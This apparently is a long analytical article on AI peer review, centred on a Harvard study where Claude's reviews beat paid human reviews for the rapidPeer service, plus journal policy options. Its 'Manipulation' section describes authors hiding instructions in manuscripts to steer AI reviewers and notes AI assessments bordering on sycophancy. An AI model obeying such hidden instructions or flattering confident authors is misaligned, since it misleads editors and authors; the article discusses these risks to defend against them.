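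One reason may be that the AI reviewer could not reject papers. Authors whose papers were rejected may well resent the human reviewers who recommended it and view a long, helpful report with no verdict more favourably. King and Worthington avoided this problem because rapidPeer's human reviewers don't give verdicts either.

In 320 written answers, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings, and a shallow understanding of the paper's field. This shallow understanding closely resembles the most common fault that Kim and colleagues found, even though the two studies used different systems and covered different subjects.

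The committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Almost half (46.6%) agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, and a simple one-prompt AI review found 43%. This suggests that King and Worthington could have got even better reviews from Claude by having it work in stages. But a good AI reviewer can still miss a third of the flaws in a paper. The full system did worst on flaws in the paper's claims to significance, finding 45%.

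### Medical journals point in both directions

Two 2026 studies of medical journals seem to contradict each other. A study in *BMJ Open* compared AI and human reports on 119 articles and found the human reports more detailed and more varied. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues studied 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal and found the AI reviews better on most measures.

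The cardiology study compared 77 human reviews with 41 AI reviews from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all of them in one format, removing the headings and numbered lists that are often signs of AI writing. Two experienced editors who did not know the source then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that AI did significantly better on five criteria, including precision and balance, but their table shows six, because comprehension of the manuscript also passed the usual threshold for significance.

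The two results may be compatible. The cardiology editors scored one review at a time, so similarity between reviews did not lower their scores. The AI scores also varied less than the human scores, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points compared with 2.0, but reviews can be consistently good and still lack variety. The findings on detail are harder to reconcile because the cardiology editors rated the AI reviews as more precise, though differences in the models and instructions may explain this.

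AI reviews in a study by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok showed signs of the same lack of variety. They covered a narrower range of themes than human reviews and paid less attention to interpretation and originality, according to *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026). Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment.

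Zancanaro and colleagues focused more on whether reviewers agreed with the journal's final decision. The AI recommendation matched it for 67.5% of the manuscripts, and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 71.9%. The human reviewers had an advantage because the editors read their reviews before deciding. The AI may also have had an advantage, because it could search the web, all 40 papers were eventually published somewhere, and Zancanaro and colleagues describe no step to stop it from finding them.

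Matching an editor's decision is also a doubtful measure of a review's quality. Matsubara (2026), in a letter also called *AI as a peer reviewer*, points out that acceptance depends on factors such as timing and the journal's policy. A lower-ranked journal once rejected a manuscript of Matsubara's that a top-ranked journal then accepted after minor formatting changes. The AI reviewers in the cardiology study recommended either major revision or rejection for every paper.

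A third medical study, *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, is still at an early stage. An experienced editor rated 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions to the *BMJ*. On a five-point scale, the AI reviews averaged 4.1 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews averaged 2.7. The AI reviews also scored higher for constructiveness and for comments on the writing, tables and figures. Five papers and one editor are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the models were from 2024 and early 2025, so AI reviews can sometimes outscore human ones without the latest model. Alahdab and colleagues plan to extend the study to 200 submissions and to survey the authors.

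### Paid experts in the social sciences

Klotzbücher and colleagues studied papers much more like rapidPeer's. They used 45 economics and social science papers that The Unjournal had paid experts to evaluate, and gave GPT-5 Pro the same criteria as the experts. Both rated each paper from 0 to 100 and critiqued it.

The study mainly tested whether GPT-5 Pro ranked the papers in a similar order to the experts. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between two experts was 0.43. Between GPT-5 Pro and a single expert it was about 0.44, after correcting for averaging several experts, which makes agreement look better. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few papers, but the model seems to have agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

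GPT-5 Pro also gave higher ratings than the experts, averaging 81 to their 74, and it avoided extreme scores. It raised nearly all of the experts' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others.

This result is weaker for AI than King and Worthington's, but it answers a different question. A reviewer can write more useful comments than a colleague without ranking papers any better. The low agreement between the experts also shows why human opinion is hard to use as the standard. If two paid experts often disagree about which of two papers is better, a model can't agree closely with both.

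### AI that helps human reviewers

All these studies compare AI reviews with human ones. Thakkar and colleagues instead tested using AI to help people improve the reviews they wrote. They ran a randomised trial at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. According to Kim and colleagues, the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and an AI agent encouraged reviewers to write more specific comments that authors could act on.

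A reviewer who wrote "the experiments are weak" might be asked which experiments, and what would make them stronger. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* summarises the outcome as more specific and actionable feedback and better reviews.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the AI's advice caused the improvement. In the AAAI survey, by contrast, people who liked AI may have been more willing to answer. But a specific comment can still be wrong, and the trial tested advice for improving points that reviewers had already thought of. Such advice would do little to help a reviewer who had not noticed the paper's main flaw.

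King and Worthington compared AI alone with humans alone, so their study doesn't show whether a human with AI help would do better than either. When AI was clearly the weaker reviewer, it made sense to have humans write the review and AI help edit it. If the AI review is usually better, a more natural test is whether an expert can improve it, perhaps by deleting trivial comments and adding ones that require knowledge of the field.

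### Why the studies disagree

The main comparisons differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Usually one paid expert per paper | GPT-5.5 and three former editors, without the papers | GPT-5.5 chose AI in all 134 matched pairs; editors chose it in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Best and worst of up to three journal reviewers | 45 scientists who knew the subfield | GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 49% of papers and the worst on 73% |
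| Biswas and colleagues | Multi-stage system | Ordinary conference reviews | Authors and committee members, not blind | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Unselected journal reviews | Two blinded editors | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| Klotzbücher and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro | Paid expert evaluations | None; they compared ratings of papers | Agreement similar to that between two experts |

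Newer models must account for some of Harvard's larger gap, since ChatGPT 3.5 could not have written Claude Opus 4.8's reviews. But progress has been less steady than the version numbers suggest. Kim and colleagues turned their study into an automated test that combines how many of a model's criticisms are good with how many of the good human criticisms it also finds. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5, and the older Opus 4.5 scored 50.9. Opus 4.8 may have been a large improvement, but it would have to be an enormous one to explain the whole difference between rough equality and 134 straight wins.

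AI did best against rapidPeer's well-paid experts, although it would be expected to have a larger lead over tired, unpaid reviewers. This may be partly because the top-rated reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study was the best of up to three chosen by the editors of a selective journal, while rapidPeer usually supplies one reviewer, whose work may vary in quality. About 8% of the criticisms from the top-rated Nature reviewers were wrong or unclear, compared with 21% from the lowest-rated ones. rapidPeer's 15.9% falls between the two, which fits this explanation. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rapidPeer's reviews are good without being the best that human experts can produce.

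The choice of judge probably matters more. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review nearly every time, and the former editors, who had not read the papers, preferred it 87% of the time. Scientists who knew the subfield and had the papers rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review on 49% of papers, and at least as good as the worst on 73%. Those figures include ties, so the AI's share of outright wins was lower. The AI's lead seems to shrink as the judges know more about the paper. We would expect this pattern if Li's objection to the former editors is right, but it could have another cause, because the studies also used different models and subjects.

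Kim and colleagues' automated test also suggests that AI judges are too lenient compared with experts. The AI judge passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on the composite test, while the scientists passed 60%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 75% and 53%. However, the two sets of reviews were not necessarily identical, and the AI judge might have been equally lenient towards human criticisms.

Finally, the results depend on whether judges rate whole reviews or single criticisms. Judges give a whole review credit for covering more of the paper, which helps AI reviewers because they are very thorough. *Rubrics, Not Vibes* (2026) cites a study of 16,087 manuscripts from the journal *eLife*, in which an AI system assessed 93% of the claims in a paper on average and human reviewers assessed 68%. King and Worthington set no limit on the length of Claude's reviews and compared the reviews across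 seven areas, which favors thoroughness. Kim and colleagues limited the AI to five points and rated each one, so choosing good points mattered more. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5's advantage mostly disappeared once they allowed it no more points than a human.

### What the Harvard study adds

The Harvard study strengthens the case that AI reviews are at least as useful to authors as ordinary human ones. Most recent studies already pointed that way, but AAAI's respondents knew which reviews were AI, and the cardiology editors compared AI with whichever reviewers the journal had found. King and Worthington used paid reviewers and editors who did not know AI was involved, and the AI reviews still did better.

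The human reviews in Kim and colleagues' study came from the *Nature* journals and *eLife*, which publish them, so a model may have been trained on the reviews it was compared with. They blocked the publishers' websites but could not remove any reviews from the models' training data. rapidPeer's reviews are private, so Claude is very unlikely to have seen them.

The Harvard result on accuracy conflicts with earlier evidence. Kim and colleagues found that all three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated human, and AAAI's respondents thought AI reviews contained more technical errors than human ones. King and Worthington found about a third as many errors in the AI reviews as in the human ones. Better models may explain the difference, and so may the shorter reading list. The audits also counted different things. King and Worthington checked any statement that the manuscript could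 confirm or contradict, including simple descriptions of the paper. Kim and colleagues rated only criticisms, which could fail if they were unclear or if an expert saw that they were mistaken. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Claude misreads a manuscript less often than a human expert does, but it is less certain that its criticisms are right more often.

The study provides little evidence about AI reviewers' ignorance of what is normal in a field. A complaint that would puzzle any specialist can still be consistent with the manuscript, so the claim audit would pass it. Former editors from other specialties might not notice the problem either. Social science has many of these conventions. For example, an economist may accept a sample that a psychologist would consider unrepresentative, and a reviewer who applies the wrong standard will create unnecessary work for the author.

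Above all, the Harvard study does not address the narrow range of AI criticism, because it compared reviews only two at a time. If Claude asked 100 of the 124 authors for the same kind of robustness check, each request might be sensible and each review might be better than the professor's, but 100 papers would change in the same direction. The human reviewers would have made more mistakes but also raised a wider range of concerns.

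The overlap among AI reviews does little harm to an author who wants one review before submitting, but it matters more to an author who asks three models and takes their agreement as confirmation. When three human reviewers independently make the same complaint, they are probably right, because human reviewers so rarely overlap. Agreement among three AI reviewers is much weaker evidence, since they often make the same points anyway.

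King and Worthington already have most of the data they need to measure this. In one of their robustness checks, Claude and GPT reviewed the same manuscripts, and ten manuscripts had two human reviews. They could split those reviews into single criticisms and count the matches, as Kim and colleagues did, but use the same number of criticisms from each reviewer so that review length did not distort the result. Ten manuscripts would give only a rough figure for agreement between human reviewers. They could also check how often Claude made the same request across all 124 papers, which would show whether its advice was pushing different authors towards the same kind of paper.

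## What the finding means for rapidPeer and similar services

The Harvard result is awkward for IQSS, which still pays experts to write reviews even though AI reviews did better in the study. IQSS now has to decide whether to keep offering human reviews, and authors whether to wait for them.

### What King and Worthington say about their service

King and Worthington disclosed creating and running rapidPeer as a conflict of interest, according to EconoTimes. Their policy advice is for journals, and neither the abstract nor the introduction discusses what should happen to rapidPeer.

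Jones concluded that the result puts the service's future in doubt. Jones also reports that King set out to prove the value of human reviews, which makes it less likely that the two designed the comparison to favor the AI.

IQSS does not appear to have announced any change to rapidPeer since the study came out. On 26 November 2026, its roadmap for the service did not mention AI. IQSS had edited the page since June, dropping a plan for paid marketing and adding a reference to early-stage research, but those edits may predate the study. The roadmap's goals are still fast reviews, better incentives for reviewers and more promotion.

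King and Worthington have made their service easier to replace. The paper's supplementary appendix covers both the guidelines for human reviewers and the tuned prompt, so any author with a strong model can now request reviews similar to those that beat rapidPeer's.

### What an author gets from each

| | rapidPeer | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Social scientists at three universities | Anyone with access to a strong model |
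| Wait | About 30 days | Minutes or hours |
| Cost | Free to the author; Washington University put it at about $500 per submission | Under $1 per paper at AAAI's 2026 conference |
| After a revision | A new submission and another wait | A new review straight away |

The wait for a human review is a bigger drawback than the cost, especially for an author who wants comments on several drafts. At $500 each, all 134 human reviews would have cost $67,000, or less than $10,000 a year.

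Human reviewers can work faster when paid to. In a six-month pilot at the journal *Biology Open*, two of the ten academic editors sent manuscripts to reviewers who received either a fee for each rapid review or a retainer. *Fast & Fair peer review* reports that quality held up in the editors' assessment and that paying per review was more cost-effective. IQSS might shorten its 30 days by paying extra for speed, but a professor still couldn't read a whole paper in ten minutes.

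AI also provides most of the benefits that rapidPeer advertises. On its website, rapidPeer tells authors that they can catch flaws before a journal does, without using up a submission. Stephen Chaudoin says there, "You only get so many bites of the apple with journals." Andrew Reeves of Washington University values getting feedback while a manuscript is still in progress, which is even easier with AI. IQSS also wants to make authors less nervous about showing unpolished work, and many people would be less embarrassed to show a rough draft to AI than to a senior colleague.

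King and Worthington tested one review of one draft, though, so their study can't show whether a fifth round of AI review still helps. A model can nearly always find something else to criticise, and an author who keeps revising until the criticism stops may end up with a paper better suited to the model than to its readers.

### AI tools that authors can already use

The simplest tool is an ordinary chatbot with good instructions. Erz has used language models for informal reviews for a few years, to find remaining problems before a colleague or a journal sees the paper. This endorsement is useful because Erz criticised the Harvard study's methods and doesn't accept its larger claims.

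Researchers have also built dedicated tools, including the CMU Paper Reviewer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The Stanford tool gives papers scores, which its developers calibrated on reviews from the 2025 ICLR conference. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that these scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other, which is a modest standard because reviewers often disagree. Authors also can't learn what to fix from a score alone, and a score based on machine learning papers may be of little use to a sociologist.

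Another tool, AI-Paper-Review, is closer to what rapidPeer does. Several AI reviewers comment on a draft independently. The tool then groups similar comments and ranks them by importance and frequency. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes a test of the tool on 20 computer architecture submissions. The AI comments covered a significant fraction of the issues that human reviewers had raised, along with some they had not.

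The ranking should help authors deal with long lists of comments. But the number of AI reviewers that make a comment is a poor guide to its importance, because AI reviewers so often repeat one another.

Developers' own tests of their tools also need scrutiny. In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman objects that QED Science tested its AI tool against journal rank, a poor measure of scientific quality, instead of independent expert reviews. QED Science calls the tool's evaluations "prestige-free", but when Blekhman looked up the authors' institutions for the preprints in the tool's top 1%, the usual famous names appeared, such as Harvard, Stanford and MIT. This doesn't prove bias, since famous institutions may produce more of the best papers. Authors can reduce the risk of bias by removing their names before uploading a draft.

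The best-supported choice for a social scientist is probably a strong general model with either rapidPeer's guidelines or the tuned prompt, because King and Worthington tested both on social science drafts.

### What a human reviewer can still add

Researchers know many things about their fields that nobody has published. A political scientist might have heard at a conference that a survey firm's interviewers made up answers in one region, or that another team is about to publish the same result. Web search would not find either. Specialists who rated AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* journals complained most often about ignorance of a field's norms, which people mostly learn on the job.

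The Harvard study probably gave human reviewers too little credit for this kind of knowledge. A former editor from another field could not tell whether the rumour about the survey firm was true, and the claim audit would have classed it as unverifiable. But nobody knows how many of the 134 human reviews contained such knowledge.

A rapidPeer reviewer could easily be asked to review the same paper for a journal, so the review gives the author an idea of how the field will react. If the reviewer thinks someone settled the question years ago, others may think so too, even if they are wrong. However, a single reviewer is a small sample, and AI reviews are starting to serve the same purpose. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites an AI detector that classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR's 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. Authors who submit to a conference like that can get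 an AI review beforehand to see roughly what some of their reviewers will send them.

rapidPeer also offers a kind of credential. It asks authors to acknowledge the service in their papers, because this "signals that your manuscript has undergone expert, independent review". The signal is weak, since readers can't tell from it what the reviewer thought, and the author may have ignored every comment. The acknowledgement would mean more if the reviewer read the revised draft and confirmed that the author had fixed the main problems. Readers would learn even less from an acknowledgement of an AI review, because anyone can get one.

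Junior researchers might hope that a human review would also bring them a useful contact. It won't, because the service is double-blind.

### Should IQSS close the service or change it?

IQSS could close rapidPeer and give authors the tuned prompt instead. They would get better reviews by almost every measure in the study, and get them sooner. But closing the service would free the time of only about 20 reviewers a year. It would also end one of the few sources of private, paid human reviews, which researchers need to test new models. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (2025) already uses The Unjournal's paid evaluations to measure how well AI reviews and rates research.

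A better choice for now is for the author to revise the draft with AI until the obvious problems are gone, then send it to an expert. Fichtl and colleagues conclude that current AI reviewers are valuable mainly for their breadth, not for superior judgment, which suggests using the human reviewer mainly for judgment.

IQSS would then need to change its instructions to reviewers. It now asks them to be comprehensive, which the AI is good at. It could instead ask for the paper's most serious problem, anything relevant that the author could not have read, and a prediction of how the field will respond. A good answer might take half a page. Reviewers could write it before seeing the AI review, so that it doesn't influence them, and then mark which of the AI's comments the author should ignore.

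This only works if people write the human reviews themselves. 新智元 cites a randomised experiment at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, in which 22.5% of the responding reviewers assigned not to use AI admitted using it. Paid reviewers may also be tempted to use AI, and an author who already has an AI review gains little from another that a professor has lightly edited.

IQSS could also keep human reviewers only for certain kinds of work, such as qualitative papers and grant or book proposals. The study included few qualitative papers, and it didn't cover proposals, which rapidPeer's *Author Guidelines* allow. However, this limited coverage doesn't mean that humans would review such work better.

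Choosing among ordinary papers would be harder. 新智元 reports that the three former editors agreed with one another 80% of the time. If they all judged the same ten pairs, this means a majority preferred the human review for only one paper in ten, and IQSS would have to identify that paper before anyone had reviewed it.

### A trial that could settle the question

The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned authors to receive an AI review, a human review or both. Blinded specialists would rate each draft before and after revision. Conferences have shown that experiments on reviewing are feasible, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports one conducted at ICML.

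The main difficulty is rapidPeer's size. A standard formula for the number of papers needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the difference between two groups' average ratings, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the ratings of a paper's first and revised drafts. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level. If d is 0.5 and r is 0.7, each group needs 32 papers. Three groups would need 96 papers, which would take about five years to collect at 20 submissions a year. If d is 0.25, the trial would take about 19 years.

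Publication would take even longer to measure. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of papers that the first journal accepts would take about 355 papers per group, and filling all three groups would take more than 50 years of submissions. IQSS could still record acceptances, but it should base its decision on the ratings of the revised drafts.

IQSS could save time by leaving out the group that gets only a human review. Few authors will want to wait a month without trying AI, and IQSS could not stop them from using it privately. Every author could get an AI review, and a randomly chosen half could also get a human review. That would take 64 papers, or just over three years, if the human review improved the ratings by half a standard deviation. It would go faster if other paid review services joined.

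This shorter trial would show whether a human review is still worth having after an AI review, which is what IQSS needs to know. It would not test whether AI reviews improve papers more than human ones do. If the human review made the revised papers clearly better, that would justify keeping the service despite the 30-day wait. If the trial found no difference across 64 papers, there could still be a benefit smaller than half a standard deviation, and IQSS would have to decide whether that was worth an expert's time.

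## What the finding means for journals

IQSS could spend three years on a trial before deciding what to do with rapidPeer. Journals have less time because submissions are growing quickly and many reviewers already use AI, regardless of the rules. Their choice is also harder because a journal's reviews help an editor decide what to publish, and the Harvard study tested only how well AI advises authors.

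### What journals allow now

Fichtl and colleagues surveyed the rules for reviewers at 111 conferences and journals, including 26 leading conferences on AI and language technology and a group of medical journals. They sorted the policies into four kinds: AI prohibited, AI partly allowed, AI in active use, and no policy at all. AI researchers know the technology best, but their own conferences disagree:

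| Conference | Subject | AI in reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | AI in general | In active use |
| AAMAS | Software agents | Prohibited |
| CVPR | Computer vision | Prohibited |
| ACL | Language technology | Partly allowed; reviewers may polish their writing with it |
| ACM Multimedia | Multimedia | Partly allowed; reviewers may make a review more readable but may not upload the manuscript |
| COLT | Theory of machine learning | Partly allowed; reviewers may not upload the manuscript |
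| ICML | Machine learning | Partly allowed; the policy lists only what reviewers may not do |

A conference can forbid reviewers to paste papers into a chatbot and still commission its own AI review, using a model and prompt it chooses. Authors then know which review came from an AI, and the human reviewers have to form their own opinions.

Bans on private use are hard to enforce. 新智元 cites a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers use AI in reviewing, many of them against the rules. PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of papers that have not yet been through a journal, has had similar trouble. Sansing (2026) writes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site sometimes finds reviews that look AI-written but carry no declaration, and that other reviewers declare their use of AI but publish several reviews in very quick succession. PREreview still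 expects people to write all its reviews, and wants a policy that makes AI use visible without punishing anyone for it.

Rules for authors are no easier to enforce. Kevin Munger, a journal editor, describes the problem from the reviewer's side in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026). In two months, three reputable journals asked Munger to review papers that seemed to be largely AI-written. All three required authors to disclose AI use, and in each case the authors had disclosed too little or nothing. Munger told the editors, who said they would not act. Munger judged the papers by their style, and such judgments are fallible, but a disclosure rule is of little use if editors won't look into complaints.

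Journals are under pressure to automate because they receive so many papers. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues in which language models raised researchers' output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. *More Versus Better*, an editorial in *Organization Science* by Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, calls the situation in peer review an "emerging crisis". AAAI coped by tripling its programme committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma, but few journals could recruit on that scale.

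Reviewers' growing reluctance makes this worse. At the five Elsevier journals where fewer invited reviewers were accepting, editors had to send about 4.6 invitations to get two reviews of a paper in 2010 and 6.5 in 2017. If submissions then grew by half, editors would send more than twice as many invitations as in 2010.

### One paper's route through the proposed system

King and Worthington discuss several choices for journals. One of them, by 字母榜's account, is to end routine human review. AI would do most of the checking, a human editor would make the final decision, and experts would help when needed. Turner sets out how such a system might run. Suppose a political scientist has written a paper on whether text-message reminders raise voter turnout:

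1. The journal publishes an official review prompt, which anyone can use.
2. The author runs the manuscript through the prompt and revises it. The first AI review might point out that some reminders went to old phone numbers, so the author adds an analysis without those people. The next review drops that complaint but asks for a new survey of non-voters, which the author thinks is unnecessary.
3. The author submits the paper, the final AI review, and a letter explaining why there is no new survey.
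4. The editor gets a second AI review, using a prompt that the journal keeps private.
5. If the case is hard, the editor asks human experts. The editor might do so here if the second review also demanded the survey.
6. The editor decides whether to publish the paper.

Most of the reviewing would therefore happen before submission, when a round of comments takes minutes. By contrast, Turner's paper on AI in peer review had been with a journal for more than six months by October. The authors had returned a revision in less than a week, but the paper was delayed because at least one reviewer was then unavailable or did not respond.

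The letter would also save work. Heng Li dreaded answering every item on an AI's list of 30 comments, but here the author would explain only the disagreements that remained after revision.

The Harvard study supports the second step best, because that step closely resembles what rapidPeer does. The study supports the steps that lead to a decision much less.

The third step also has a loophole. A model's reviews of the same draft vary, so an author could run the prompt many times and submit the most favourable review. If favourability is normally distributed, the best of ten reviews will be about 1.5 standard deviations more favourable than average. An author could also edit the review. A journal can prevent both by running the official prompt itself when the paper arrives.

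The private prompt in the fourth step tests a paper on questions the author has not seen in advance. If a paper does well with the public prompt but badly with the private one, the author may have fixed little beyond what the public prompt covers. But the same model will have the same blind spots with both prompts, so the journal would learn more by using a different company's model for the second review.

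The fifth step depends on the editor recognising a hard case. An editor will readily notice an open disagreement, but a paper would look easy if both AI reviews missed a serious error in it. Journals could therefore also send human experts a random sample of the papers that seem easy.

The journal would need to run that sample for more than a year, because finding no serious errors in the first year would not be enough to show that the AI reviews were safe to rely on. Suppose the journal sends out 75 seemingly easy papers a year, each to one human reviewer, and 5% of them contain a serious error that the AI missed. If a reviewer has a one-in-four chance of noticing such an error, the journal has a 61% chance of finding at least one in the first year (1 − 0.9875⁷⁵ ≈ 0.61) and an 85% chance within two years.

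### Similar proposals

Paul Bloom had already suggested something similar in his essay *Could AI Be Better at Peer Review Than Humans?*, which Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed on 26 September, almost four weeks before the Harvard paper came out. Turner describes Bloom's proposal as half-serious and close to King and Worthington's, "down to the public prompt".

The essay also called for an experiment in which researchers and editors from the sciences and the humanities would compare human and AI reviews. King and Worthington ran part of that experiment, with three editors and papers from the social sciences. The comparison remains untested in the humanities, so the result may not apply to a journal of literary criticism or history.

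*Fighting Fire with Fire* also proposes using AI as a structured first reviewer. In a summary for their university, UC Davis, the researchers advise journals to replace hidden AI use with open use that authors can contest. They would limit AI to tasks that a journal can validate and keep people responsible for final judgments. They also want journals to run pilots that measure speed, accuracy, reviewers' effort, and how new or risky work fares.

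The last of those measures is the most important and the easiest to leave out. A journal can see within weeks that decisions have become faster, but it may take years to find out that it has been rejecting unusual papers that other researchers would have found valuable.

Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) described another plan on 3 December, also in response to rising submissions and a shrinking pool of reviewers. Journals that want to change how they run peer review can now test several designs against each other.

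### Writing to please the prompt

If a journal publishes its prompt, authors will write their papers to satisfy it. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates the danger with familiar advice for researchers, such as registering a study in advance and testing whether the results depend on choices made along the way. The advice is good, but once reviewers require it of every paper, authors concentrate on looking rigorous and neglect work that earns no credit, such as better theory or exploratory research. The post argues that this could happen even if AI were used only to show human reviewers which checks a paper had passed.

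For example, an author with a month left before submission could rethink a weak explanation of why reminders affect turnout, or add six more statistical tests. If the tests are more likely to earn a favorable AI review, the author will probably add them and leave the explanation as it is.

The Harvard study can't show how large this problem would be, because its 124 drafts were written for human readers and hadn't been revised against an AI reviewer. Suppose a draft has ten faults and the model can detect six. After a few rounds of revision, the author has fixed those six, and the model's final review finds nothing wrong, although four faults remain. The editor sees only this final review, which is much less informative than the first.

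Authors already try to please a journal's reviewers by guessing what they like, and well-connected authors guess better because they know more of the people involved. If the journal published its AI reviewer's prompt, a graduate student at a small university would have the same information as a Harvard professor. Critics could also read the prompt and object if it undervalued theory, which they can't do with an anonymous reviewer's private taste.

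That is a good argument for making the prompt public, but the other four faults would remain. A human who reviewed the paper at that point would be more useful than one who spent two pages of a first-draft review on faults that AI could have found.

### Manipulation

Some authors will try to trick the AI, most crudely by hiding instructions in the manuscript that a person would not notice. In July, Ananya (2026) reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools were still vulnerable. New guidelines in South Korea, included in Retraction Watch's September list, ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI.

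The Harvard result offers little reassurance about cheating. Authors send drafts to rapidPeer because they want criticism, and most could not have known that an AI would read them. But authors who submit to a journal have a motive to cheat, since their careers may depend on the decision.

Hidden text is probably the easier kind of manipulation to deal with. A journal can give the AI only what a human reader would see on the page. It can also treat a hidden instruction as misconduct, because an author would have no innocent explanation for it.

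Persuasive writing is harder to police because journals can't forbid confidence. A paper that describes its methods with great confidence may get a gentler review than an equally good paper that admits its limits. James Zou told Stanford HAI that some of AI's subjective assessments "can even border on sycophancy". Human reviewers can be persuaded in the same way, but an author can't try twenty versions of an abstract on one to see which works. An author could do this in an afternoon with an AI reviewer whose prompt is public, which is another reason for the second review to use a private prompt and a different model.

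### The same taste everywhere

AI reviewers repeat one another much more than human reviewers do, so journals that rely on them could favour the same kind of paper. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder says he thinks this is the problem that better models will not solve. He expects leading models to apply a conference's written criteria much better than its average reviewer, and calls the current system "a pretty low bar". But even a model that applied the criteria perfectly could have a single set of preferences that every author would have to satisfy.

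Wilder sees an advantage in the randomness of human review, because it gives very different ideas a real chance of being accepted. Suppose an unusual paper has a 15% chance of acceptance at any one journal, and its author tries six. If the journals decide independently, the paper has a 62% chance of acceptance somewhere (1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62). If all six follow the same AI model's recommendations, and the model recommends accepting 15% of such papers, the chance remains 15% however many journals the author tries.

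Real journals fall between these extremes. Human reviewers in a field share many prejudices, and King and Worthington list resistance to unorthodox findings among the known faults of human review. Under their proposal, an editor who favored unorthodox papers could also overrule the AI and publish them.

Editors would have to do this often, though, and an editor who overrules two AI reviews takes a risk that following them would avoid. If the paper turns out to be wrong, people will ask why the editor ignored the warnings.

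Journals could deliberately preserve some variety. They could write different prompts, use different models, or reserve a few places in each issue for papers an editor likes despite an unfavorable AI review. They could also choose among sound papers by lottery, which would keep the randomness Wilder values without relying on bad reviews.

### Depending on a few AI companies

King and Worthington also discuss the influence that a few AI companies would gain. A company could raise its prices or retire the model that a journal had tested. It could also change how the model behaves, so that the same paper would get a different review in March than in January. Journals in some fields would face a conflict of interest, because they publish research on AI companies and their products.

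In the study, AI reviews still beat the human ones when GPT wrote them instead of Claude, so journals could switch AI suppliers without going back to worse reviews. They could also run an openly available model on their own computers, but they would first have to test whether it reviewed as well as Claude.

Few journals have the staff to test a model each time it changes. A scholarly society could do this for all the journals in its field by keeping a set of old manuscripts with known faults and testing each new model on them. It would have to keep the manuscripts private, or developers might train their models on them.

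Many journals already depend on companies. When Munger complained about undisclosed AI writing, some editors said they could not act, and Munger blames the journals' corporate owners. An AI supplier would add a second company whose interests might differ from the researchers'.

### Confidentiality

A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot shares someone else's work without permission, which is why some conferences forbid it.

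King and Worthington's proposal largely avoids this problem. The author runs the first AI review and can decide whether to trust the company with the paper. For the editor's second review, the journal can use a business account, name the company and ask for consent at submission.

Consent means less if every journal in a field requires it, because a researcher who distrusts AI companies would then have nowhere to publish. Some authors can't consent, for example because they promised to keep the interviews they quote on university computers. Journals would need to offer these authors another option, either human reviewers or a model run on the journal's own machines. If that option were much slower, authors would not be entirely free to refuse consent.

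### Who answers for a mistake?

An AI can't apologise, lose its reputation or explain itself at a conference. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes a dispute from autumn 2026 that shows why this matters. An anonymous author had two AI agents, based on Claude and ChatGPT, redo the analysis in papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. A third agent checked the results. The author reported problems in a post but released no data or code, so nobody could check the agents' work. The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the post, and Zucman called it a hit job.

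The dispute took place outside any journal, so no editor could ask the anonymous author for the code or give Saez and Zucman a chance to reply first. Kelkar expects AI-driven review to produce "more heat than light" and reduce public trust in science unless researchers fundamentally change how they organise publication.

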